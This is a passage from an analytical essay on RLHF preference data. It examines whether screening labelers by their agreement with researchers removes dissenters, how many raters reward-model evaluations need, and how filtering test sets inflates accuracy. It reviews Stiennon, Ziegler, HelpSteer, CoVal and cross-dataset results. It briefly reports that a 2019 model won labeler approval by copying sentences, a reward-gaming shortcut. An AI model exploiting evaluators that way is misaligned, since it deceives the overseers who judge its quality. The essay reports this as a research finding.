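The clearest sign of opposed preferences is accuracy well below 50%. Random answers pull accuracy toward 50% but never past it, however careless the labelers are. This remains true if people are more careless on difficult or tedious comparisons, a possibility that the simple model ignores. A labeler whom the model matches on 2 contested items out of 20 is almost certainly expressing a different preference. (Misreading the instructions, or the buttons, could have the same effect, but then the labeler would also score below 50% on shared items.)

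Researchers have to identify the contested items without using the labels they test on. If they pick the comparisons where a labeler disagreed with the model, accuracy on those will be low for everyone, including careless labelers. They can instead choose items by topic in advance, or use half of the labelers to find the items and the other half to measure accuracy. Inoshita splits annotators in a similar way, so that the same noise doesn't affect both the ceiling estimate and the classifier's test.

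Asking labelers the same question twice tests their effort without depending on anyone else's taste. If carelessness and noise are independent each time, type A and type B labelers both give the same answer twice 82% of the time, while a labeler who answers at random 40% of the time does so only 62% of the time. Around fifty repeated comparisons would usually be enough to distinguish that labeler from the other two types. Auditing against an expert takes more comparisons. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that, under optimistic assumptions about the auditor, distinguishing a fully attentive labeler from a less attentive one took 100 to 500 inspected comparisons on three of four preference datasets, because people were close to evenly split on most of the pairs.

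Statistical models of labelers can also misclassify disagreement as carelessness. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a common method that gives each annotator a "rationality" parameter, which scales the score differences to reflect how reliably that person follows them and is the same in every context. In the two-type example, a model that had learned type A's scores would fit type B labelers with a parameter a little under half of type A's. It would therefore treat type B labelers as unreliable, even though they reliably follow different scores of their own. A personalized reward model can represent this difference because it can give the same response different scores for different people.

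*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general way to separate the causes. It draws on survey research and psychological testing, which routinely treat an answer as an imperfect measurement. Its framework distinguishes four sources of variation in labels: item difficulty, an annotator's stable tendencies, momentary lapses, and real differences in what annotators believe the right label is.

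Chew and colleagues used a dataset of 500 sentence pairs, for which four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from the other and explained why. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. When any departure from the consensus counted as an error, error rates varied more between items (standard deviation 0.74 on a log-odds scale) than between annotators (0.30). When only labels that annotators later rejected as their own mistakes counted, error rates varied more between annotators (1.19) than between items (0.05). The between-annotator figures are rough because there were only four annotators. Still, the reversal suggests that "labeler error" can mean quite different things depending on whether labels are compared with the group's consensus or with the labeler's own later judgment.

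Chew and colleagues propose modeling how often each annotator endorses every other annotator's labels to decide whether a task has one shared truth or several. Their model has separate terms for the labeler, the judge, the item and the labeler-judge pair. If items account for most of the variation, the annotators are probably all measuring the same thing, and some items are harder than others. If certain pairs consistently endorse each other, the annotators probably fall into camps. The last row of the table above is a simple version of this idea. Two type B labelers agree with each other as often as two type A labelers do, while careless labelers agree with nobody, including each other.

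### More labels cannot replace more labelers

Suppose a team wants to know a reward model's accuracy over a whole population but can afford only 40 raters. Asking each of them for more labels seems a natural remedy. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound that shows where this stops working. Their Proposition 1 concerns a fixed classifier, such as a reward model that the team has already trained and now wants to test. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference between its average loss on the collected data and its true average loss over the population is at most

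(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + V))], where g = ln(2/δ)

Here m is the number of raters, no longer the majority share, and n is the number of labels from each rater. The loss can be any measure of error between 0 and 1. For pairwise accuracy, it is 1 when the model picks the wrong response and 0 otherwise. The quantity g depends on how much confidence the team wants and is about 3.69 for 95% confidence.

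W is the variance of the loss within a rater. The model predicts some of a person's choices correctly and others incorrectly, so a small sample of them gives an uncertain estimate of its average loss for that person. This uncertainty is W/n, which shrinks toward zero as the number of labels per rater, n, grows. V is the variance between raters, which measures how much the model's average loss differs from one person to the next. Only adding raters reduces the effect of V, because even a thousand labels from one person don't show how well the model predicts anyone else.

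The proof treats each rater's average loss as a single observation. The raters are independent draws from the population, so a standard inequality limits how far the mean of m such observations can differ from the true value, given that each has variance W/n + V.

In the two-type example, the model's error rate is 10% for type A and 26% for type B. With 70% type A and 30% type B, V is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.16², or about 0.0054, and W is about 0.121. The table compares the bound at 95% confidence with the ordinary margin of error (1.96 standard errors) for the same sample.

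| Raters | Labels per rater | Total labels | Bound (points) | Ordinary margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 9.5 | 4.1 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 7.7 | 2.5 |
| 40 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.8 | 0.5 |

With 40 raters, going from 100 labels each to an unlimited number lowers the bound by only 0.2 points. Spreading the same 4,000 labels over 1,000 raters lowers it from 7.7 to 1.7. Barreto and colleagues note that for a fixed total the bound is smallest with one label per rater, but here using 4,000 raters would lower it only to 1.6. One label per rater would also prevent a team from computing individual scores or checking anyone's consistency, so a team that wants to distinguish dissent from carelessness should use far fewer raters and collect more labels from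 each.

The bound is guaranteed to hold, but it is loose. The ordinary margin is a better guide to the error a team should expect, but it shows the same pattern. Even with unlimited labels, the margin for 40 raters is 2.3 points, about as large as the difference between screened and unscreened labelers in the example.

Training selects the reward model that best fits its labels, so a bound for a fixed classifier doesn't apply when the model is tested on those same labels. Barreto and colleagues' Proposition 2 covers this case by adding a term for the number of distinguishable classifiers that training could have produced. The term grows only with the logarithm of that number, but the number is enormous for a large neural network. With 40 raters, a choice among about 270 billion classifiers is enough to push the bound above 1, and 38 yes-or-no settings can produce that many. Because the loss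 is always between 0 and 1, a bound above 1 gives no information about it. The proposition supports the general advice to recruit more raters, but it can't provide a useful bound for a system like InstructGPT.

Both propositions also assume that the raters are random draws from the population of interest. If all the raters passed a screen, the formula describes only people who would pass it. In the example, recruiting more raters through the same screen makes the measured accuracy converge on 87.4%, while accuracy across everyone, screened or not, remains 85.2%.

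Shared working conditions create a related problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters whose judgments shift under stress, perhaps after hours of distressing material. These shifts average out if they differ randomly from person to person, but not if they push in one direction. For example, if 20% of annotations come from people whose conditions make them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting response, the overall preference for it rises by 3 points, regardless of the number of raters.

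Raters who share a vendor and a schedule may also resemble one another, so that each adds less information than an independent rater would. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of people in a cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. With 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values for illustration, and they note that nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF annotators. If it is anywhere near 0.1, a large vendor workforce provides much less evidence than its size suggests.

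### A test that could separate the explanations

To find out whether a screen changed what a reward model learned, researchers should have screened labelers, unscreened labelers and the researchers themselves judge the same comparisons under the same instructions. They should also train one reward model on each of the two labeler pools, with equal amounts of data, and test each model on people and comparisons that were absent from training. Some comparisons should appear twice to check whether judgments are consistent.

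Training two models can provide information that testing one cannot, but in the original two-type example that information doesn't show up in accuracy. Type A labelers are a majority in both pools, so both models score type A's response higher on every contested item and have identical accuracy on every group. The models differ only in how much higher they score it. The model trained on screened labels predicts that 77% of labelers choose type A's response on contested items, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.22. The model trained on unscreened labels predicts 66%, a difference of 0.66. Reinforcement learning uses the scores, so the first model would push a chatbot more strongly toward type A's preferences. Researchers should therefore compare predicted probabilities as well as accuracies.

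Accuracy becomes informative when the screen changes which type is in the majority. If 60% of people are type B, the same screen reduces their share to 40%, so the two reward models make opposite predictions on contested items.

| Reward model trained on | Accuracy on screened labelers | Accuracy on unscreened labelers | Accuracy on researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened labelers | 83.6% | 80.4% | 100% |
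| Unscreened labelers | 80.4% | 83.6% | 80% |

The change is clearest in the column for the researchers. With this screen, such a reversal happens whenever type B makes up between 50% and 69% of the population. The screened model would then match the researchers perfectly but differ from most people on every contested item, and a team that tested it only on screened labelers would not notice the problem.

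The remaining difficulty is sample size. In the original example the gap between the groups is 2.2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap with a test at the 5% significance level, the number of labelers needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance in group 1 + variance in group 2) / gap²

The formula uses the variance between labelers, which is about 0.0034 for the screened group and 0.0054 for the unscreened group. For a gap of 0.0224, it gives about 138 labelers per group. That ignores noise within labelers, as if each had judged an unlimited number of comparisons. The number rises to 166 if each labeler judges 100 comparisons, and to 279 if each judges 20. With 40 labelers per group, roughly the size of the whole InstructGPT team, the chance of detecting the gap is only about one in three even without that noise, so finding no significant difference would be very weak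 evidence that the gap is absent.

Testing only on contested items makes the gap between groups five times larger, at 11.2 points, but barely reduces the minimum number of labelers needed. The differences between individual labelers also grow fivefold, from 90% against 74% to 90% against 10%. The test still has to distinguish a group that is 16% type B from one that is 30% type B, and that takes many labelers, however many items each one labels. Contested items do reduce the number of labels needed. With twenty contested items per labeler, the test requires about 144 labelers per group, against 279 with twenty ordinary comparisons.

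Showing that a minority exists takes much less data. Ten unscreened labelers include at least one type B person 97% of the time, and that person's score on twenty contested items would clearly identify them as type B. For finding out whether a reward model fails some group of people, a small study with well-chosen comparisons is better than a large one that reports a single average.

Another economical option is to give every recruit the trial and keep those who fail. In the example, about 17% of candidates fail, nearly all of them type B. The model matches them 74% of the time, against 87.4% for those who pass. That 13-point gap is easy to detect with a few dozen people. Real failures would include careless candidates as well as dissenters, so researchers would still need the contested items and the repeated comparisons to tell them apart.

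Whichever version researchers choose, they should recruit the groups through the same vendors at the same time, so that shared conditions affect all the groups alike. If each group of 138 came from its own vendor and the correlation between labelers from the same vendor were 0.1, each group would provide about as much information as nine independent labelers.

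## Experiments that change which labels a reward model learns from

OpenAI was already selecting labelers by their agreement with researchers two years before InstructGPT. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model that learned from labelers' comparisons of summaries. The researchers defined a good summary as one they would judge to be good, and they hired labelers only because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. During paid training, new labelers sometimes learned right away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later fired the lowest performers.

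### How closely labelers matched the researchers

On the comparisons that researchers had labeled most, labelers agreed with researchers 77 ± 2% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4% of the time. The margins are one standard error, so the difference could easily be chance. Labelers' agreement with researchers is roughly as high as annotator calibration can make it, since the researchers themselves disagree on about a quarter of comparisons.

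The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons first, agreement reached about 95%. Discussion may have corrected oversights, or one researcher may have given way to another. The labelers also had a chat room for discussing difficult comparisons, so some of their agreement may have the same causes.

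Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If each labeler had an independent 72% chance of matching the researchers on every comparison, a majority of three would match them 81% of the time. The smaller gain suggests that disagreements cluster on particular comparisons, where a second and third labeler often disagree with the researchers too. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons.

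They had adopted this hands-on approach after an earlier OpenAI project went wrong. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) also used Reddit summaries, but its labelers picked the best of four options, so random choices would agree only 25% of the time. In the table, the 72% covers all the 2020 training data, and the other two 2020 figures cover the subset with the most researcher labels.

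| Who is compared | 2019, four options | 2020, two options |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 38 ± 5% | 77 ± 2% |
| Two labelers | 46 ± 2% | 72% |
| Random choices | 25% | 50% |

(The main text of the 2019 paper gives 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers, but the more detailed appendix assigns it to pairs of labelers.)

For a rough comparison of the two columns, we can rescale each figure so that chance is 0% and perfect agreement is 100%. On this scale, the researchers agreed with each other about equally in both projects, at 48% and 46%, while agreement between researchers and labelers rose from 17% to 54%. We can't attribute the whole increase to screening, because the researchers also gave labelers more feedback and collected data in large batches, which made quality easier to check.

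The 2019 labelers had also passed a screen. Scale AI, the vendor, collected comparisons on which several trusted labelers agreed, mixed them into the freelancers' work and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. On summaries, the remaining labelers still agreed somewhat more with each other than with the researchers. They preferred the final model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, although the model mostly copied whole sentences from the post. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers looked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy. They call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same workforce that trained it, because a good result shows only that the model fits those workers. Held-out labelers who had passed Scale's screen might well have preferred copied summaries too, in which case the reward model would have predicted their choices correctly.

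### Leaving out workers or labels

Stiennon and colleagues tried to improve their reward model by filtering its training data, but report that this "generally hurt reward model accuracy". Labels that workers gave with low confidence were less useful for training than confident ones, but including them was still better than omitting them. Excluding workers with poorer agreement rates did not help either. The researchers describe these results briefly, without figures.

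This is weak evidence against screening, because everyone in the data had already passed the first test. It shows only that a second, stricter selection added nothing. Dropping workers also shrinks the training set, so the loss of data may have offset any gain from cleaner labels. A fairer test would replace the dropped labels with an equal number from the remaining workers.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski et al., 2025) examined whom an agreement filter removes. It used ratings and survey answers rather than reward models, taken from two datasets in which other quality checks had already identified the spammers (people who answer without doing the task properly). In one, 123 people, including 19 spammers, rated 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 crowdworkers, including 40 spammers, answered 16 questions about their work. The researchers ranked everyone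 by average agreement with the others, and by two more elaborate scores, then removed people starting with the lowest-ranked.

On the harmful-language data, the agreement filter classified people better than no filter only when it removed fewer than 10% of them, and on the survey it never did. Filters often removed people with minority opinions, and once they had removed more than about 5% of people, the average answers moved away from those of the genuine participants. Most spammers answered much like everyone else. Those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time, which can earn a high agreement score if that answer is common. An agreement filter may therefore remove a careful dissenter and keep someone who clicks "No" on every question. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators this way.

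### Training on comparisons with high or low agreement

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, selected comparisons instead of people. They took the Reddit summary data that Stiennon and colleagues had released, kept the comparisons that more than one person had labeled, and built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a deliberate spread of agreement levels and one chosen at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested all four on the same 1,267 randomly chosen comparisons.

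The model trained on the spread of agreement levels was the most accurate, and the model trained on low-agreement comparisons was clearly the worst. Gooding and Mansoor plot the accuracies as curves without giving exact figures. They also checked how well each model's scores matched experts' ratings of news summaries on four qualities. The table gives rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation.

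| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Spread of levels | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The choice of comparisons appears to change which qualities a reward model learns. Training on high-agreement comparisons worked best for factual consistency, while training on a spread of agreement levels worked best for coherence and relevance. However, Gooding and Mansoor acknowledge that the random set closely resembled the spread set, because few comparisons had enough repeat labels to choose from. These two similar sets still produced correlations of 0.69 and 0.35 with factual consistency, so differences of that size may be partly noise. Only the poor result for low-agreement comparisons, which is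 the lowest in every column, looks secure.

The same pattern appeared when Gooding and Mansoor used the reward models to train a small summarizer. They scored its summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Training with the reward model that had learned from a spread of agreement levels produced the highest ROUGE scores before overfitting set in, and training with the low-agreement model produced the lowest. The high-agreement model didn't improve scores on the two versions of ROUGE that measure shared word sequences. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that ROUGE predicts people's preferences less well than a reward model does, so these scores don't establish that readers would prefer the summaries.

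Low agreement in this data often means that two summaries are about equally good. In one example, 22 people split 11 to 11 over two similar summaries of a question about a road trip, so a reward model can learn little from that comparison. Screening labelers, by contrast, can remove a person's views from every comparison, including those where the person has a firm and considered preference.

### What reward models do when annotators are divided

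*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined why annotators disagree, using two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons with four annotators each, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The researchers counted a comparison as diverging if annotators preferred opposite responses and at least one had more than a slight preference, which was true of 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Annotators had strong preferences in both directions on 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

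The researchers then read samples of these comparisons and sorted the causes into ten categories. A comparison could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
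| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Response length was the most common cause of disagreement between annotators. For example, when asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and people disagreed about which response was better. Errors in a response, which a careless annotator might miss, played a part in at most a quarter of cases. The researchers inferred these causes from the text and agreed only moderately with each other about them. Still, a filter that treats every disagreement as a mistake would probably discard many ordinary differences in taste.

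Next, Zhang and colleagues trained standard Bradley–Terry reward models either on the majority's choice for each comparison or on every annotator's label. They measured accuracy against all the annotators' labels on 500 new comparisons. They also tested whether a small gap between the scores of two responses indicated that annotators were divided. The detection score in the table is the probability that the model rates a strongly divided comparison as more divided than one on which annotators agree, so guessing would score 0.5.

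| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, MultiPref | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, majority labels | 66.3% | 68.3% | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Standard, all labels | 64.8% | 67.8% | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance, all labels | 66.4% | 68.4% | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The standard models did slightly worse than chance at detecting divided comparisons, so their scores were, if anything, a little further apart on those than on agreed ones. One likely reason is that people often disagree about length and format, which a model can easily learn to recognize. If most annotators like longer answers, the model can learn to score them much higher, even where a large minority prefers shorter ones.

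Discarding the minority's labels barely affected accuracy but made the model more confident. On MultiPref comparisons where annotators agreed, the model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 79%, compared with 67% for the model trained on all labels. This resembles the theoretical case in which screening widens score differences without changing accuracy.

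The model in the last row of the table predicts an average score for each response and how much people's scores vary around it. It was as accurate as the standard models and was better than chance at detecting comparisons that divided people, so a reward model can learn something about where people disagree if its training data keeps their disagreements.

### Filtering the test set as well

Suppose a reward model matches labelers on 80% of clear comparisons and 50% of divided ones. On a test set with 70 clear and 30 divided comparisons, its accuracy is 71%. Removing the divided comparisons raises its accuracy to 80% without changing the model. It also hides differences between groups of labelers. In the earlier example with two types of labelers, removing the contested fifth of comparisons would raise the model's accuracy on the minority from 74% to 90%, the same as on the majority.

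This can easily happen when a team cleans its data before splitting off a test set. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) used the same filter as the later *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Annotators answered on a scale from −3 to 3 with no option for a tie. The filter kept the three closest judgments and dropped the comparison if those were more than two points apart. If four annotators answer −3, 2, 2 and 3, for example, the filter removes the −3 and keeps the comparison as a clear win for the second response. *HelpSteer2-Preference* also excluded comparisons whose average rounded to zero. Both the 6,766 training pairs and the 352 validation pairs went through this process.

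The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose from 0.489 in the raw data to 0.843 after the first two steps and 0.878 after the last. The filter would produce a high kappa almost regardless of the data, although the researchers take the final figure as a sign that the data are reliable. If three annotators answered at random, the two-point rule would discard 72% of comparisons, and the rest would have a kappa of roughly 0.8. The real annotators were far from random, since the rule removed only 10% of their comparisons, but the raw kappa of 0.489 is still a much better guide to how often people agree.

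Other teams filter in similar ways. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which introduces a set of tests for reward models, removed 15% of samples because annotators couldn't reach a consensus. Stiennon and colleagues filtered the validation set they used to choose between reward models. They kept only labels given with enough confidence that the researchers expected to agree with them 80% of the time. That filter could affect which model they chose as well as how accurate it appeared.

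A filtered test can still be difficult. In *PADMÉ* (2026), a study of how to test automated evaluators, filtering removed comparisons on which annotators split, but annotators' average confidence in the remaining ones was still only 1.51 out of 2. People can find a comparison difficult and still agree. Filtering therefore weakens a test of whether a reward model generalizes to new people mainly by removing the divided comparisons, and a team can avoid this by reporting accuracy with and without them.

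### The missing experiment

A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that trains one reward model on labels from screened labelers and another on labels from unscreened ones, then tests each model on both groups. It also found no equivalent experiment with experts and crowdworkers.

Comparisons between existing datasets are a poor substitute for these experiments. The best-known dataset collected without an agreement screen is Anthropic's 2022 data for a helpful and harmless assistant. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that Anthropic didn't select crowdworkers by their agreement on which responses were helpful or harmless, and hoped that diverse data would be worth as much as a smaller, more heavily filtered set. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues cite results from a benchmark's hardest chat comparisons, on which models trained on Anthropic's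 data scored no more than 60% and a model trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. This gap is weak evidence for filtering, because models trained on the original HelpSteer data also scored no more than 60%, even though its annotators had to pass a course and trial assignments before joining. The datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, and the benchmark doesn't test the models on labels from either group of annotators.

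Several recent experiments come close but vary something else or test on something else:

- *PrefMoE* (2026) retrained reward models on pools of 10, 25, 50 and 100 annotators, but sampled the annotators instead of screening them.
- *RE-PO* (2025) estimated a reliability for each of MultiPref's 227 annotators, but judged the resulting chatbots with an automatic evaluator.
- *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes keeping labels only from attentive users, identified by how often they prefer the stronger of two models. A careful user who likes the weaker model's style would look inattentive.

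MultiPref already contains most of what is needed to run the two-model test described earlier with experts and crowdworkers in place of screened and unscreened labelers. Each of its 10,461 comparisons has two labels from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers (*ResponseRank*, 2025). *ResponseRank* mixes the groups, training on one label drawn at random from the four and testing on the majority vote. Testing the groups separately would show whether expertise changes what a reward model learns, but not whether selecting labelers for agreement with researchers does, since a graduate degree doesn't make someone share the researchers' taste.

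## Tests on new participants and on other preference datasets

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI published in January, measured accuracy on people who had supplied no data. The InstructGPT paper doesn't report this for its unscreened labelers. The *CoVal* researchers asked about 1,000 people to write down what they wanted from a chatbot's answers to value-laden questions. They used these criteria to score responses, then tested the scores on people who had written criteria and on newcomers. Both groups preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time.

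### How written criteria become a score

Each participant saw up to 20 prompts, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, they ranked four responses and rated six ready-made criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). They could also add their own criteria, which only they rated. The researchers used language models to discard unusable criteria, which left 986 prompts with about 15 criteria each.

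A response's score on the full set, CoVal-full, is the sum of the contributions of the criteria it meets, divided by the highest achievable sum. Each criterion contributes its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Suppose 16 people give one criterion an average rating of 6, and one person adds a second criterion and rates it 10. The first contributes 12, because the fourth root of 16 is 2, and the second contributes 10. A response that meets only the first scores 12/22, or about 0.55. The fourth root limits how much the number of raters matters, so a criterion that one person rates 10 contributes as much as one that 16 people give an average rating of 5.

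The researchers also made a shorter version, CoVal-core, with up to four highly rated and compatible criteria per prompt. A response's score on CoVal-core is the share of those criteria it meets. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, CoVal-core omits both the full set's criterion against adding moral or religious commentary and its criterion in favor of including relevant Islamic context.

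A reward model learns what people want from their choices and can then score responses to any prompt. CoVal's weights come directly from people's ratings, so anyone can see why one response scored higher, but it can only score responses to prompts that have criteria. The experiment therefore tests new people and new responses, but not new prompts. CoVal also has less room to pick up individual quirks than a reward model does, because no optimizer fits its weights to anyone's choices and about 16 people contribute to each prompt.

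### Returning participants and newcomers

OpenAI recruited the original participants through an online platform and required them to read English. They lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and OpenAI acknowledges that its recruitment criteria introduced selection bias (*Collective alignment*, 2025). Participants took a quiz on writing good criteria, but OpenAI didn't penalize wrong answers or require participants to agree with the researchers about which response was better.

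For the follow-up, 685 of them returned and 297 new people from 31 countries joined. Comparing returning contributors with newcomers doesn't show what an agreement screen would have changed. The returning group may also be more careful than average, since OpenAI had told participants that thoughtful work could earn invitations to paid follow-up studies.

The follow-up covered 140 of the prompts. For each, participants ranked three responses: the one the original crowd had ranked highest, a rewrite that added points from the criteria, and a rewrite that aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity. Returning participants saw only prompts they had already worked on.

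| What the scores had to match | CoVal-full | CoVal-core |
|---|---|---|
| Returning participants' choices, new responses | A little over 60% | A little over 60% |
| New participants' choices, new responses | A little over 60% | A little over 60% |
| The crowd's order, new responses | 75% | 76% |
| The crowd's order, original responses | 61% | 58% |

Hitzig and colleagues chart the exact rate for each group and the rate at which two raters agreed, but they give no more precise figures in the text. They calculated agreement by taking every pair of raters who had judged the same two responses and counting how often both chose the same one. Comparisons with more raters therefore have more weight, since 20 raters form 190 pairs and 10 raters form 45.

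Equal accuracy on the two groups is good evidence that the criteria weren't peculiar to the people who wrote them, but weaker evidence that people want the same things. Each contributor was one of about 16 people behind a prompt's scores, so accuracy would be only slightly higher for contributors even if individual tastes varied widely. In the earlier example with two types of labelers, if both groups were 30% type B, accuracy would be equal across the groups, but the scorer would still be wrong about type B labelers on most contested items.

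The test could also have missed a modest drop in accuracy. InstructGPT's reward models lost about an eighth of their advantage over guessing on held-out screened labelers, and a proportional loss for CoVal would be about 1.4 percentage points. Even if every participant ranked 20 prompts and all their choices were independent, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 0.9 points. The real margin is larger because one person's choices resemble each other and the three comparisons in a ranking are related.

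The choice of responses may matter more. The prompts were contentious, but all three responses in the follow-up were variants of the crowd's favorite, which makes it harder to find groups with opposed preferences. For example, one original prompt asked whether people should stop eating beef. In the released data, 14 people ranked its four responses by personal preference. Seven put a balanced overview alone in first place, while five chose an answer that defended personal freedom. A follow-up based on the overview would leave out the answer those five liked best.

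### Matching a crowd is easier than matching a person

The same scores matched about 61% of individual choices and 75% of the crowd's ranking, which the researchers calculated by averaging each response's position across raters. Averaging removes most individual disagreement, so the scores only have to be higher for the more popular response.

The two figures also give a rough idea of how divided the raters were. Suppose a share m of raters prefers the more popular response in every pair, and the scores favor that response 75% of the time. The accuracy on individual choices is then

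0.75m + 0.25(1 − m)

Setting this to 61% gives m = 72%, so two raters would agree about 60% of the time. Even a scorer that always matched the majority would be right about individuals only 72% of the time. This is an estimate, because the size of the majority varies between pairs and the scores were probably right more often where the majority was large.

Agreement with the crowd also doesn't measure agreement with the minority. CoVal-core matched the crowd as well as CoVal-full did, even though it leaves out criteria that conflict with more popular ones. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues discarded minority labels from reward model training, accuracy barely changed.

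Changing the responses affected the results much more than changing the people did. Agreement with the crowd's order was 14 to 18 points higher on the new responses than on the original ones, even though participants had written the criteria after seeing the originals. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing these figures directly, because the follow-up used three responses per prompt instead of four, and the responses' scores were closer together. That is a good reason to doubt any comparison that changes the people and the responses at once.

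OpenAI had already tested the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, with the original participants. A reasoning model ranked the responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. This is closer to a direct measure of calibration to the developer than anything in the InstructGPT paper, although the ranking model had been trained on data related to human preferences. The disagreements clustered in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, so agreement on some subjects could be much lower than the 80% average.

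### Reward models on other teams' datasets

Researchers can also test a reward model on new people by measuring its accuracy on another team's data. Meta did this in 2023 when it built its Llama 2 chat models. The Open Assistant project's reward model, which hadn't been trained on Meta's data, matched 67.7% of choices in Anthropic's helpfulness data but only 53.8% in Meta's.

Meta's own helpfulness model scored only 63.2% on the same test, so low scores on it needn't mean that Meta's annotators had unusual tastes. The model was right 80.7% of the time when annotators had called one response significantly better, and 54.7% when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. Both groups of comparisons came from the same pool of annotators, so the difficulty of the comparisons alone can change accuracy by 26 points. Meta's model did better on Anthropic's data, at 72.0%, but its training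 mix included other organizations' public datasets, so that figure is poor evidence that it generalizes to new people.

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test by training each reward model on a single dataset. They were mainly studying whether a large model can learn from a smaller model's labels, but they also trained large models on the original labels. The table shows the accuracy of those models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, on three helpfulness datasets.

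| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | 67.8% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0% | 79.3% | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 71.3% | 77.3% |

In each column, the model trained on the matching dataset did best. Across these three datasets, three harmlessness datasets and two families of models, training on a different dataset of the same kind lowered accuracy by 5.2 points on average. Replacing the original labels with a smaller model's labels lowered it by a further 0.2 to 2.8 points, depending on the method, so the change of dataset mattered more than the quality of the labels.

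Comparing figures along a row exaggerates the accuracy lost by training on different data. The HelpSteer3 model falls from 79.3% on its own test set to 61.0% on Anthropic's, a drop of about 18 points. But a model trained on Anthropic's data reaches 72.6% on Anthropic's test set, so about 7 of those points reflect a harder test. Training on different data accounts for the other 11 or 12.

The UltraFeedback results make it doubtful that the remainder comes from a difference in taste between NVIDIA's annotators, who labeled HelpSteer3, and Anthropic's crowdworkers. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, yet the model trained on them predicted the crowdworkers' labels better than the model trained on NVIDIA's annotators did (64.7% against 61.0%). It also predicted the NVIDIA annotators' labels better than the model trained on Anthropic's crowdworkers did (71.3% against 67.8%).

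An even stranger result comes from the harmlessness test set of PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that compares safer and less safe responses. The Llama model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 89.3%, while models trained on two other datasets scored 92.6% and 96.5%. The second model family showed the same pattern. If accuracy depends mainly on whose judgments a model has learned, the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF should have had an advantage.

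### Why a drop can't be assigned to the labelers

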